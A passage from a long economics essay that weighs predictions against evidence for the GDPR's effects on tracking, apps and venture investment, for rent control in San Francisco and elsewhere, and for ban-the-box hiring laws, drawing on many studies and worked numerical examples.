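By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall, although advertising still had 6 percent fewer links than before the law and 6.3 percent more concentration. The law may still have been limiting vendor use, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and might have had more by December without it. The rise in concentration may also have been more than a temporary shock. Johnson reports that vendor use fell and concentration rose again around late 2020, when the industry tightened its standard method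 of requesting consent, and around April 2021, when the French regulator set a deadline for websites to comply.

Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share, which neither side seems to have expected. Fines are based on worldwide revenue, so a firm with 2 percent of its customers in the EU risks the same fine as a firm with equal revenue whose customers are all European. But it has little to gain from tracking those 2 percent. The law therefore gave some foreign websites more reason to protect Europeans' privacy than European websites had.

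Recent work suggests that the market changed little in the long run. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, concludes that websites embedded fewer trackers after the GDPR and that trackers shared fewer identifiers with one another, but that the industry's structure is largely the same and may be more concentrated. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) tested a prediction based on incentives, that the companies supplying websites with cookie banners would respond to regulators by converging on lawful, privacy-friendly designs. The study found that banners from 18 suppliers still differed substantially in design, even on websites that had only recently bought a banner.

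### Apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third in 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million. Around 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. In the following quarters, 47 percent fewer new apps entered.

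The exits mattered little to users, because the apps that left around the deadline made up only about 3 percent of usage. The loss of new apps could matter much more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 44 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent, almost as much as entry overall. The law therefore seems to have prevented successes and failures nearly alike, whereas higher costs would have deterred only the failures if developers had known in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues put these results into a model of the app market and estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32 percent.

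The paper acknowledges that it had no control group. In the year after the GDPR, 42 percent of apps made by EU developers left, compared with 38 to 50 percent for developers in six countries outside the EU. The paper relied instead on when apps left and which ones did. Nearly 30 percent of apps that asked for access to sensitive information left within a quarter, compared with 16 percent of the others.

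In a reply, Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) pointed to Google's own removal of apps as a more ordinary explanation. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would soon have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated apps for the first time in the store's ten years. It was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The decline began in late March 2018, almost two months before the law applied, with a loss of more than 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop.

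The reply seriously weakens the finding about exits. Google's purge would also have affected apps that asked for sensitive information, so either the purge or the law could explain the difference between 30 and 16 percent. The finding about new apps is stronger because Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. However, entry began to fall on both stores before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but the market may also have been filling up. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The law clearly deterred some developers, but a 32 percent loss to consumers is plausible only if the law caused nearly all of the fall in entry.

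### Investment in new firms

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that EU ventures made 26 percent fewer deals a month, relative to American ones, after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The drop was 31 percent for ventures that depended more on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six. The published abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports a considerably smaller effect between the law's passage in 2016 and its enforcement.

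These patterns fit the critics' argument well, since a privacy law should hurt young, data-dependent firms most. The size of the effect is less certain, because investors can move money between Europe and America. Suppose each has 100 deals, and the law leads investors to shift ten from Europe to America, leaving 90 and 110. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a fall of 20 percent, twice the true fall of 10 percent. The results were similar when the study compared the EU with the rest of the world, which reduces this worry but does not remove it, because investors can move money there too.

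Early estimates also spread faster than later corrections. ITIF reported in a 2018 headline that venture capital for EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50 percent. That figure came from a first draft of the same study, which had at most six months of data after the deadline and estimated 18 percent fewer deals.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers and Mario Leccese, uses a stricter design. It compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the law. This removes any general slump in European investment, which would affect both kinds of industry. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the comparison groups. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic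 Venture Investment* notes that annual venture investment averages 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States, and that European start-ups rely on American money to close the gap.

Company accounts also support the argument about fixed costs. A study of firms in 61 countries attributes an 8 percent fall in profits to the law. The loss was almost twice as large among small technology companies, while large technology companies had no such loss. By contrast, a study of nearly 267,000 European and American firms found no significant effect on profit margins overall and a fall of 1.9 percent in data-intensive sectors.

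### People who refuse and people who stay

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studies refusals directly, using data from a firm that places advertisements on online travel agencies' websites and recognises visitors by their cookies. It compares major European countries with countries without the law. The number of cookies fell by 12.5 percent, so a substantial number of people were using their new right to refuse. The remaining visitors were 8 percent easier to track, meaning that the firm was more likely to see the same cookie again.

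This seems to have happened because privacy-minded people had already been deleting their cookies, which made each of them look like several visitors. If 90 people keep their cookies and two others delete theirs after every visit and come five times each, the firm sees 100 visitors, ten of whom never seem to return. If those two people refuse consent, the firm sees 90 visitors, each a separate person it can track. Its records have shrunk by 10 percent, although only about 2 percent of people refused. If the same thing happened on the travel sites, fewer than 12.5 percent of the people who visited them opted out.

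The firm's advertising revenue dropped immediately, but advertisers then bid more for the remaining visitors, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. Its software predicted who would buy about as well as before. The higher bids help explain why automated advertising survived, though critics had expected firms to lose value in proportion to the data they lost. People who consented may be worse off in one respect, because other people's refusals made them easier to follow. Whether this hurts them depends on whether firms use the data to show them better offers or charge them more.

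### The missing side of the ledger

Most measurements so far are of firms, so adding them up would not give the law's net effect. The law was meant to give people control over their data, and some of the harm to firms comes from people using that control. When someone refuses tracking and an advertiser loses a sale, the advertiser's accounts include the loss, but the person's gain goes unrecorded. Johnson acknowledges that economists may have documented the law's unintended consequences and neglected its intended ones.

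Firms use less data under the law. Johnson cites Demirer and colleagues, who used records from Microsoft's cloud service and found that in the law's second year EU firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 percent less computing. This is the best evidence that the law did what its text requires, but it does not measure how much people value the change.

Attempts to measure that value have produced little. Before the law applied, researchers asked Polish university students how much they would pay for four of the rights it would give them, and the answers came to €6.50 a month. Across the EU's roughly 450 million people, that would be about €35 billion a year, which is large compared with most estimates of the cost. But students' answers to a hypothetical question are a weak basis for that figure, and people often say they value privacy and then give up their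 data for very little. Counting data breaches does not help much either, because the law requires firms to report breaches they might once have kept quiet, so reports can rise while security improves.

Supporters' claims about trust have been less accurate. Paul Bauer and colleagues surveyed the same Germans before and after the law and also ran an experiment. They expected to find more trust in the organisations that collect data, but found no effect. Yearly surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in their sense of control over their data.

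*The Bright Side of the GDPR* (Choe, Matsushima and Shekhar, 2025) presents a model in which the law can benefit both firms and users. In it, requiring firms to ask permission increases demand for a digital service, because people who dislike sharing their data can now use it without doing so. This is a reasonable argument for expecting gains, but like the critics' case it rests on theory, and the fall in web visits does not obviously support it.

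### Proposals to loosen the law

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping detailed records of how they use data. In November 2025 it proposed broader changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would narrow the definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI models on such data without consent, and require firms to report only serious breaches, within 96 hours. It would also let people set their cookie preferences once in their browser instead of on every website.

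Much of the argument for loosening the law draws on Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission in 2024. Draghi said in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones. Demirer and colleagues had arrived at the same figure by observing how far firms cut their use of data and calculating how large a price increase would have produced that response, not by adding up bills from lawyers and software suppliers. A law that tells firms to hold less data is supposed to make holding it more expensive, so the 20 percent figure shows that the law had an effect. Whether that effect was worthwhile depends on the benefits to people, which the calculation leaves out.

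The research supports some of the proposed changes better than others. Evidence that small firms suffered more is a reasonable argument for lighter record-keeping requirements, and evidence that cookie banners have not converged on lawful designs is a reasonable argument for moving the choice into the browser. But all of the GDPR's provisions took effect together, so nobody has measured their separate effects. The evidence cannot show how much investment would return, or how much privacy people would lose, if the EU narrowed the definition of personal data.

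### What each side got right

| Prediction | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms will suffer more than large ones | Critics | Hit |
| The market for data will become more concentrated | Critics | Hit in 2018, unresolved since |
| Investment in new firms will fall | Critics | Probable hit |
| Automated advertising will collapse | Critics | Miss |
| People will gain control over their data | Supporters | Hit for the data that firms hold, miss for how much control people feel they have |
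| People will trust online services more | Supporters | Miss |
| Large platforms will lose power | Supporters | Miss, since they gained on their rivals |

Critics of the law correctly predicted that firms would spend money and cut vendors, and supporters correctly predicted that some people would refuse tracking. Neither side predicted how large these effects would be. Some companies forecast their own compliance spending, but those figures were budgets rather than predictions of how the law would affect the market.

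Both sides' arguments were incomplete. Critics left out the rise in the value of the customers who stayed, which protected advertising revenue. Supporters assumed that regulators would enforce the law from the start and that websites would ask for consent fairly. But most websites made agreeing easier than refusing, and regulators did little about it for more than two years.

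## Rent control and the supply of housing

Economists disagree about minimum wages, but nearly all expect a cap on rents to shrink the supply of rental housing. Governments froze rents during the world wars. Most laws since then have been milder, limiting how much a landlord can raise the rent each year.

### Why a cap should shrink the rental stock

An owner lets a flat for as long as that pays better than selling it. Suppose a flat would sell for $400,000, and the owner could invest that money at 4 percent and earn $16,000 a year. Rent of $2,000 a month, less $6,000 a year in costs, leaves $18,000, so the owner keeps letting. If the city caps the rent at $1,700, the owner has only $14,400 left and does better by selling to someone who will live there. The owner could also skimp on repairs, or demolish the building and put up one that the law does not cover. Developers make the same calculation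 before they build, so a cap that applies to new buildings should lead them to build less.

At a cap of $1,900, though, the owner would still clear $16,800 and keep renting out the home. The argument therefore implies a loss of rental homes only when the cap is low enough, and the size of the loss depends on how easily owners can sell, convert or rebuild.

Rent control also gives tenants a reason to stay in flats that no longer suit them. For example, a widow may stay in a flat that once housed a family. People who cannot find a controlled flat compete for uncontrolled ones, which pushes up those rents.

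In 2012 the University of Chicago asked its panel of leading economists whether limits on rent increases in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. PolicyEd reports that 52 percent strongly disagreed, 43 percent disagreed and 1 percent agreed. American Experiment's *Evidence on Rent Control* gives 81 percent disagreeing and 2 percent agreeing. The two counts probably differ because one weights the answers by each economist's confidence. In comments printed in the Kent Clark Center's *Rent Control*, Richard Thaler suggested that the next question should be whether the sun goes round the earth. Pinelopi Goldberg agreed that price controls discourage supply, but added that without rent control only the richest 1 percent would be left in Manhattan.

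In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a 5 percent cap on yearly rent increases by landlords with more than 50 homes. The Kent Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* reports that 72 percent of the center's panel of economists expected the cap to substantially reduce the number of apartments for rent over ten years, and at most 7 percent disagreed.

### San Francisco's building-age cut-off

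San Francisco's 1979 law limited yearly rent increases to 7 percent in existing buildings. Legislators accepted part of the economists' argument and exempted new buildings to avoid discouraging construction. They also exempted owner-occupied buildings with four or fewer flats. Small buildings made up 44 percent of the city's rental housing in 1990, and large companies had begun buying them and selling a share to a live-in owner to qualify for the exemption.

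Voters narrowly abolished this exemption in November 1994. The law still applied only to buildings from 1979 or earlier, so a small block built in 1978 came under rent control and a similar one built in 1981 did not. By then the law limited yearly rent increases to 60 percent of inflation, but landlords could charge each new tenant the market rent.

Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used this cut-off for a difference-in-differences comparison. Using commercial address records up to 2016, they tracked people who were renting in small buildings at the end of 1993, and compared those in buildings from 1900 to 1979 with those in buildings from 1980 to 1990 in the same neighbourhoods. The two groups had been moving at similar rates before the vote. The results were much the same when the comparison included only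 covered buildings from 1960 to 1979, which are more like the newer ones.

Landlords responded much as textbook theory predicts. By the late 2000s, the number of renters in covered buildings was about 15 percent lower, relative to the comparison buildings, and the number of renters with rent control was 25 percent lower. Covered buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership. The losses were larger in neighbourhoods where house prices were rising fast, which is consistent with owners weighing rent against the sale price.

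The new residents were also richer. Diamond and colleagues had no data on incomes, so they inferred them from where people living in these buildings in 2015 had lived five years earlier. They estimate that the converted and rebuilt homes attracted people with incomes at least 18 percent higher than those of residents of comparable buildings. The law seems to have contributed to the gentrification that its supporters hoped to prevent.

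### What happened to rents across the city

Nobody could measure the effect on citywide rents directly, because San Francisco is a single housing market with no unaffected part to compare with the rest. Diamond and colleagues inferred from the loss of rental homes that market rents probably rose. They estimated the increase at 7 percent in an early version of their model.

Covered buildings lost 15 percent of their rental housing. Small buildings held 44 percent of the city's rental housing, so the city lost at most 6.6 percent, and probably less, since some small buildings were too new to be covered. Owners moved into many of the lost rentals. Their number rose by about 8 percent of the covered buildings' former population, so the total number of residents fell by only about 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. If all the buyers would otherwise have rented in San Francisco,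 their purchases reduced the demand for rentals as well as the supply, and the effect on other renters was equivalent to losing about 3 percent of the city's rental housing. In that case, a rent increase as large as 7 percent is plausible only if renters are very reluctant to leave the city.

The comparison may also overstate the landlords' response. If the law raised market rents, owners of exempt buildings had more reason to keep renting them out. Part of the gap between the two groups would then come from exempt buildings that would have left the rental market without the law.

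### How some tenants gain and others lose

In the early 2000s, 18 percent of the comparison group still lived at their 1993 address. The share was 3.5 percentage points higher among covered tenants, an increase of 19 percent. Covered tenants were also 4.5 points more likely to live in San Francisco, so most of those whom the law kept in their flats would otherwise have left the city. The effect was especially large for Hispanic tenants, and probably for Black tenants, though the sample of Black tenants was small.

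These tenants valued the law, since they could have moved and chose to stay. It benefited them but harmed people who rented later.

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 flats rent for $2,000 a month each. A law covers 400 of them, owners withdraw 60 of those, and market rents rise by $100. The 340 remaining covered tenants each save $400 a month, or $136,000 in total, while the 600 tenants in uncovered flats pay $60,000 more in total. Renters as a group gain, leaving aside the 60 households that lost their homes. Fifteen years later, only 40 of the original covered tenants remain, and together they save $16,000 a month. The other 900 households, many of which were not living in the city when the law passed, pay a total of $90,000 more a month.

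In San Francisco, only about one in eight of the tenants covered by rent control still lived at their 1993 address after 2005. Diamond and colleagues point out that current renters can vote for rent control, while many of the people who will pay for it have not moved to the city yet.

Rent control also gave covered tenants insurance against large rent increases, a benefit the textbook argument usually leaves out. Tenants cannot buy insurance against a 40 percent rise in their rent. Someone with no ties to a neighbourhood can avoid such a rise by moving somewhere cheaper. Someone with a job, a school and friends nearby loses a good deal by moving, so a cap is worth more to them than the money it saves in an average year. The San Francisco results fit this account, since the effect was strongest among older tenants and those who had already lived at their address for years.

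The protection was uneven, however. Among older tenants who had moved in recently, those in neighbourhoods with fast-rising prices were less likely to stay than the comparison group. Landlords there had the most to gain from a vacancy, and they could pay a tenant to leave, move in themselves, or evict everyone and take the building off the rental market.

### What recurs across the studies

Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, a summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, collected 206 works on the effects of rent control since 1967. He counted how many found that each outcome fell, rose or did not change:

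| Outcome | Fell | No effect | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled rents | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply of rental homes | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| New construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Tenants' mobility | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncontrolled rents | 1 | 2 | 14 |

The results mostly match the textbook predictions, though supporters are right that rent control usually lowers the rents it covers. All 14 studies of misallocation, meaning homes that end up with people they do not suit, found that rent control made it worse. Whether lower mobility is bad depends on why tenants stay. A tenant who turns down a better job elsewhere to keep a cheap flat counts as less mobile, and so does one who avoids being priced out of a neighbourhood.

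A count like this gives equal weight to small and large effects, and to weak and strong studies. An earlier version, *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, covered 60 journal articles, of which only three used difference-in-differences. Another 25 used simple regressions that compare places at one time, and 10 only described the data. Cities tend to adopt rent control when housing is already scarce, so simple comparisons can make the law appear to have caused the shortage that prompted it. Publication bias may also affect the count, since nine of the ten published studies of supply found a fall, compared with only three of the six unpublished ones.

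The effect on quality is less settled than the table suggests. Landlords with capped rents have little reason to maintain a flat, and Diamond and colleagues cite research finding better maintenance after Massachusetts ended rent control. But in San Francisco, covered buildings received more permits for major renovation than exempt ones, because owners renovated to get out of the law. Controlled homes can therefore decay while the city's housing as a whole becomes more luxurious.

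### When new buildings are exempt

The earlier version of the review called the effect on construction the most ambiguous. One reason is that many laws, like San Francisco's, do not apply to new buildings. Kholodilin and Kohl (2020), in *Does Social Policy through Rent Controls Inhibit New Construction?*, scored the strictness of rent laws from 0 to 1 in 16 developed countries between 1910 and 2017, and in 44 developing countries from 1980. They found that rent control reduced construction in developed countries in normal times, but mostly when it froze rents. Laws that only limited increases had no clear effect. By their summary, going from no regulation to the strictest kind reduced construction by 0.06 homes a year per 1,000 inhabitants, and countries typically complete between 2 and 15. But they estimated the model on changes in the logarithm of construction, so the figure may mean a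 fall of about 6 percent, which would be a much larger effect.

Rent control may have only a weak effect on housing supply because new buildings are exempt, developers switch to building homes for sale, or governments build social housing to fill the gap. In this respect it resembles the minimum wage, another price control that has often done less damage than economists predicted.

Rent control may even increase construction if new buildings are exempt. Germany's rent brake of 2015 capped rents on new leases in tight markets but left new buildings alone. *The Effects of Second-Generation Rent Control on Land Values* (Mense, Michelsen and Kholodilin, 2019) found that the cap raised the value of vacant land that could be built on. Cheap controlled flats attract households that would not otherwise have rented there. These households displace people willing to pay more, who then bid up the rents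 of new flats. An earlier paper by the same team found more construction in the towns with the cap. Economists' reasoning about incentives explains these results well, but the usual prediction that rent control reduces building does not account for this mechanism.

### St Paul, the Netherlands and Catalonia

In November 2021, voters in St Paul, Minnesota, capped yearly rent increases at 3 percent, and the law at first did not exempt new buildings. Forecasters predicted that landlords would withdraw homes from the rental market. The Upjohn Institute's *Affordable Housing in Minneapolis & St. Paul* reports that this prediction drew largely on research about San Francisco. But San Francisco exempted new buildings and let rents reset between tenants, so its law was a poor guide to what developers in St Paul would do.

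Ahern and Giacoletti, in *The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control*, found that average property values in St Paul fell by 4.4 to 5.8 percent after the city voted for rent control. The first version of the study, *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul?*, had put the fall at 6 to 7 percent, or $1.6 billion. Renters gained at the landlords' expense, but richer renters gained more than poorer ones. The fall in values measures what buyers expected the law to do to rents, not how many homes left the market. Reason (2022) reports that the study found only a small, statistically insignificant drop in building permits. In 2022 the city exempted new buildings for 20 years, so the original law did not last long enough for a good test of its effect on construction.

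The Dutch Affordable Rent Act, which took effect in July 2024, extended rent ceilings from social housing to mid-priced private homes. The ceilings depend on points for a home's size and quality. The government told the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, that the Act was meant to promote affordability, the availability of homes and the willingness to invest in them. At first the Act did not seem to harm supply, since the housing minister reported to the Eerste Kamer that private landlords' sales were broadly in line with previous years. According to later figures, private investors owned about 22,000 fewer rental homes at the start of 2025 than a year earlier.

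The Act applied only from the middle of that year, so it cannot have caused the whole fall unless landlords sold in anticipation. In 2026 the minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the private rental sector had shrunk by about 13,000 homes since 2024, but that taxes on landlords, higher interest rates and frequent changes of policy had also made letting less attractive. National totals cannot show how much each cause contributed. Landlords' behaviour does match the textbook prediction, though. The government wrote in a letter that they increasingly sold homes to owner-occupiers when a tenant moved out. By January 2026 the parties negotiating a new coalition were considering whether to exempt landlords with up to three homes, according to *Formatievraag 10-1-2026* (2026), a paper on the likely effects.

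The evidence from Catalonia is less favorable to rent control. *Effectiveness of Rent Controls* (2026) compares Catalan municipalities before and after a cap that took effect in March 2024. The supply of rental homes fell under every specification, but the fall in rents largely disappeared when the researchers changed the model to address a weakness in the first comparison. Research on an earlier Catalan cap was mixed, though at least one study found lower rents and no loss of supply. The 2026 results are early, and the one on rents conflicts with Kholodilin's review, where lower controlled rents are among the most reliable findings.

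### Scoring the prediction

The incentive argument correctly predicted that rent caps would affect the supply of rented homes, most clearly in San Francisco, where owners converted and rebuilt their properties. It also correctly predicted that the supply of existing rental homes would fall, a better result than for any of the predictions about jobs, crime, driving or data. Whether caps increase or reduce construction is unresolved. Strict freezes seem to reduce building, and caps that exempt new buildings may increase it.

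The Chicago panel predicted a "substantial" reduction without giving a number, so the argument can't be credited with predicting its size. San Francisco lost 15 percent of the renters in the covered buildings but at most 6.6 percent of its rental housing, and the loss depended on how easily owners could convert their buildings. A city that restricted conversions might lose fewer rental homes, though its landlords would have more reason to neglect them.

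The incentive argument left out the insurance that the law gave tenants, and the fact that many of the homes that left the rental market went to people who would otherwise have rented. Both facts affect how much harm the law does, but they don't make it a good way to keep a city affordable.

Rent control helped sitting tenants stay, so its supporters were right about the existence and direction of that effect. Their claim that it keeps a city affordable was probably wrong in San Francisco. If market rents there rose as Diamond and colleagues think, the law made the city less affordable for people who arrived after 1994. The Dutch government hoped its Act would encourage investment, but so far it appears not to have done so.

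## Bans on asking job applicants about criminal records

Critics of "ban the box" laws expected them to hurt young Black men, one of the groups the laws were meant to help.

Ban-the-box laws stop employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process, often until they have made a conditional offer. The box is the one on a job application that people tick if they have a criminal conviction, and many employers reportedly discard any form with a tick in it. Hawaii adopted the first such law in 1998, and by 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had one (Kaestner and Wang, *Ban-the-Box Laws*, 2024). Some laws cover only government jobs, others add firms with government contracts, and the broadest cover private employers generally. Most still allow a background check before the job starts.

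Supporters hoped that employers would hire more people with convictions if they met them before learning of their records. They also expected the racial gap in employment to narrow. The best available estimate is that a Black man born in the United States in 2001 had a 32 percent chance of going to prison at some point, compared with 17 percent for a Hispanic man and 6 percent for a white man.

### Guessing who has a record

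The opposing argument is about statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group for lack of information about the individual. Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone with a record, spends $200 on each interview, and finds one interviewee in three otherwise suitable. With the box, the employer rejects people with records for free and spends $600 on interviews per hire, whatever the applicants' race. Without it, some interviews go to people who will fail the background check. If 10 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants have records, each hire costs about $667 when the employer interviews only white people and $1,000 when it interviews only Black people. Racial discrimination is illegal, but it would save this employer $333 per hire, and the 60 percent of Black applicants without records would lose interviews they would have had with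 the box.

The prediction is strongest where interviews are expensive, applicants are plentiful and employers have little fear of being caught. Employers can also use age or work history to guess whether an applicant has a criminal record. Hiring algorithms could make similar guesses, and Illinois and New York City now have rules on their use.

Researchers made this prediction before many places had such laws. *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”* (Doleac and Hansen 2020) quotes several examples. In 2004 Harry Holzer and colleagues argued that giving firms more information about criminal records could make them more willing to hire young Black men. Michael Stoll wrote in 2009 that the bans might do little for people with records and would probably have "large negative impacts" on minority men without them. These forecasts rested partly on earlier studies, which had found that firms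 were more likely to hire low-skilled Black men when they could see criminal records. Later research on other kinds of information was consistent with the argument. Black employment rose by 7 to 30 percent when employers required drug tests, and bans on checking credit histories reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 7 to 16 percent.

### Fifteen thousand job applications

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested the first stage of hiring by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to shop and restaurant chains in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws there took effect. They randomly assigned each man's criminal record and his race, which they signalled through his name.

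Among employers that had used the box, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more afterwards. White men with records gained the most, apparently because employers assumed that white applicants had no record. Black applicants' callback rate ended up between the earlier rates for Black men with and without records, so those with records gained and those without lost, a pattern the critics had predicted.

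Only 37 percent of the stores had asked about records before the ban, and Rose (2021) points out in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* that callbacks across all the employers rose slightly for both races. The wider gap therefore does not mean that Black applicants as a group got fewer callbacks.

Agan and Starr also gave half of their applicants a record, and the law's effect on Black men as a group depends on the share who have one. In a hypothetical example, employers call back 14 percent of Black applicants without a record and 8 percent of those with one before the law, and 11 percent of all Black applicants after it. The average callback rate stays at 11 percent if half have records, but falls from 12.2 to 11 percent if 30 percent do.

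The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these laws, published a letter from researchers to Congress that raises another objection (NELP, 2019). The experiment randomised applicants' race but not which employers had to drop the question, so employers' treatment of Black and white applicants might have been diverging for other reasons. However, an unrelated trend is unlikely to explain a gap that grew sixfold when the laws took effect.

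Fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews, so the experiment could not measure who got hired.

### Employment of young Black and Hispanic men

Doleac and Hansen tested whether the laws affected actual employment. They used about 503,000 responses to the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, given from 2004 to 2014 by men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. Their difference-in-differences design compared metropolitan areas that adopted a law with other areas in the same region and month, and allowed each area its own employment trend.

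After a law took effect, young Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1 percent, less likely to have a job. Hispanic men were 2.3 points less likely to have one, though the statistical evidence was weaker, and the laws had no clear effect on white men. Places that adopt such laws may differ from those that don't, so Doleac and Hansen also limited the comparison to places that had adopted one by the end of 2014, using differences in when the laws took effect. In that comparison, the drop for Black men was 3.1 points.

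Several findings fit statistical discrimination. The effect on Black men was much smaller in the South, where they make up more of the workforce and are harder to avoid hiring. It was larger when unemployment was high and employers had more applicants to choose from. Black men aged 35 to 64 without a degree became 2.8 percentage points more likely to work, which is consistent with employers switching to people less likely to have a recent conviction.

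The survey does not ask about convictions, so these figures are net effects on men with and without records together.

The 3.4-point fall in employment is hard to reconcile with what the laws covered. By 2013 a third of low-educated young men lived under some ban-the-box law, but only 3 percent lived under one that applied to private employers. State and local government employed about 5 percent of young men in this group, so a 3.4-point fall confined to those jobs would have eliminated two-thirds of them. Kaestner and Wang found that the laws had almost no effect on young Black men's government employment. Nearly all the loss must therefore have come from private firms, most of which could still ask applicants about criminal records.

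Doleac and Hansen expected some spillover into private hiring. Walmart, Target and other companies voluntarily stopped asking about criminal records on applications, and people with records may have applied for government jobs instead of private ones. But a national chain that drops the question everywhere affects places with and without a law, so its decision should not create a difference between them. Local firms that copied their city government could explain part of the fall, though probably not most of it.

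### Later years and a second survey

Kaestner and Wang roughly reproduced the original estimate for the period to March 2014, then extended the data to 2019. By then, laws covering private employers applied to 26 percent of low-educated young men, so any harm should have been easier to detect. The estimated effect on young Black men after 2014 was a gain of 2 to 2.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, the estimate was a loss of about 2 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero but too imprecise to rule out a loss of 3.4 points.

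A stronger economy might explain the change, since Doleac and Hansen had found less harm when unemployment was low. Kaestner and Wang think the early result was probably spurious. They traced it to laws that covered only state employees, which appeared to cut young Black men's employment by 10 percentage points even though about 2 percent of the sample held state jobs. In places with many state workers, where such laws should matter most, the effect was close to zero.

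Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The CPS estimates barely changed. But in the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger government survey, with the corrected coding, the laws had no detectable effect on employment. The difference between the two surveys' results was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Burton and Wasser found no evidence that it came from who was sampled or how the surveys were weighted, and only limited evidence that it came from how often each survey runs.

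Doleac and Hansen had already argued against relying on the ACS, because its employment questions changed in 2008 and its documentation warns against comparing answers from before and after. When they used only data from 2008 onwards, the ACS also showed a significant fall in employment for young Black men. With Burton and Wasser's corrections to the data on the laws, the ACS no longer supports the original finding, but nobody has fully explained why the surveys disagree. The ACS is larger, so it should be better at detecting an effect of the size the CPS shows, which is a reason to doubt the 3.4-point estimate.

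Doleac and Hansen do not seem to have published a reply. According to Vital City's *Evidence Over Intuition*, a review of Doleac's book *The Science of Second Chances*, Doleac still thinks the laws have backfired.

### Whether people with records gained

Seattle's 2013 law covers public and private employers. Rose studied its effects using earnings and court records for about 300,000 people with records in Washington State. People released from prison to the Seattle area were no more likely to find work after the law than people released elsewhere, and the data were good enough to detect a change of less than one percentage point. The city was enforcing the law and had made 184 inquiries into employers by the end of 2015.

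Rose suggests two reasons for the lack of effect. Employers can still check records later, and in a 2011 survey 97 percent of retailers screened applicants' backgrounds at some point. People with records also seem to apply mostly to firms that are willing to hire them. In another survey, 59 percent of firms said they rejected no more than 5 percent of applicants because of a conviction. If people with records do choose firms this way, the fictitious men in Agan and Starr's experiment applied to many stores that a real applicant with a conviction would have skipped.

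Jackson and Zhao, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that employment among people with records fell slightly after a similar reform in Massachusetts. Rose puts the fall at 2.4 percentage points. Jackson and Zhao think the more likely cause is that people with records became choosier about jobs, which would make the fall less worrying. Kaestner and Wang doubt the estimate because the two groups being compared were already diverging before the reform.

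The best evidence that the bans help people with records is for government jobs. Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws raised the chance that a young adult with a conviction held a public-sector job by about 4 percentage points, or 60 percent. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* reports that Craigie found no sign of racial stereotyping in public hiring but called the evidence "mixed" once private employers are included. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that employment in high-crime neighbourhoods rose by about 3.5 percent after the bans. Kaestner and Wang call that increase implausibly large because only a small fraction of residents have records.

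Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, followed applicants past the first stage of hiring at one employer, a public medical centre in Texas. In September 2014 the centre voluntarily stopped asking applicants about criminal records and limited the reasons for withdrawing an offer after a background check. Across almost 23,000 applications, people with records were about as likely after the change as before it to get a conditional offer and to pass the final check. Weiss and colleagues suggest that managers who could no longer see records relied more on other traits associated with having one. The study has no comparison group, and the data do not include race.

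### Blame and prediction

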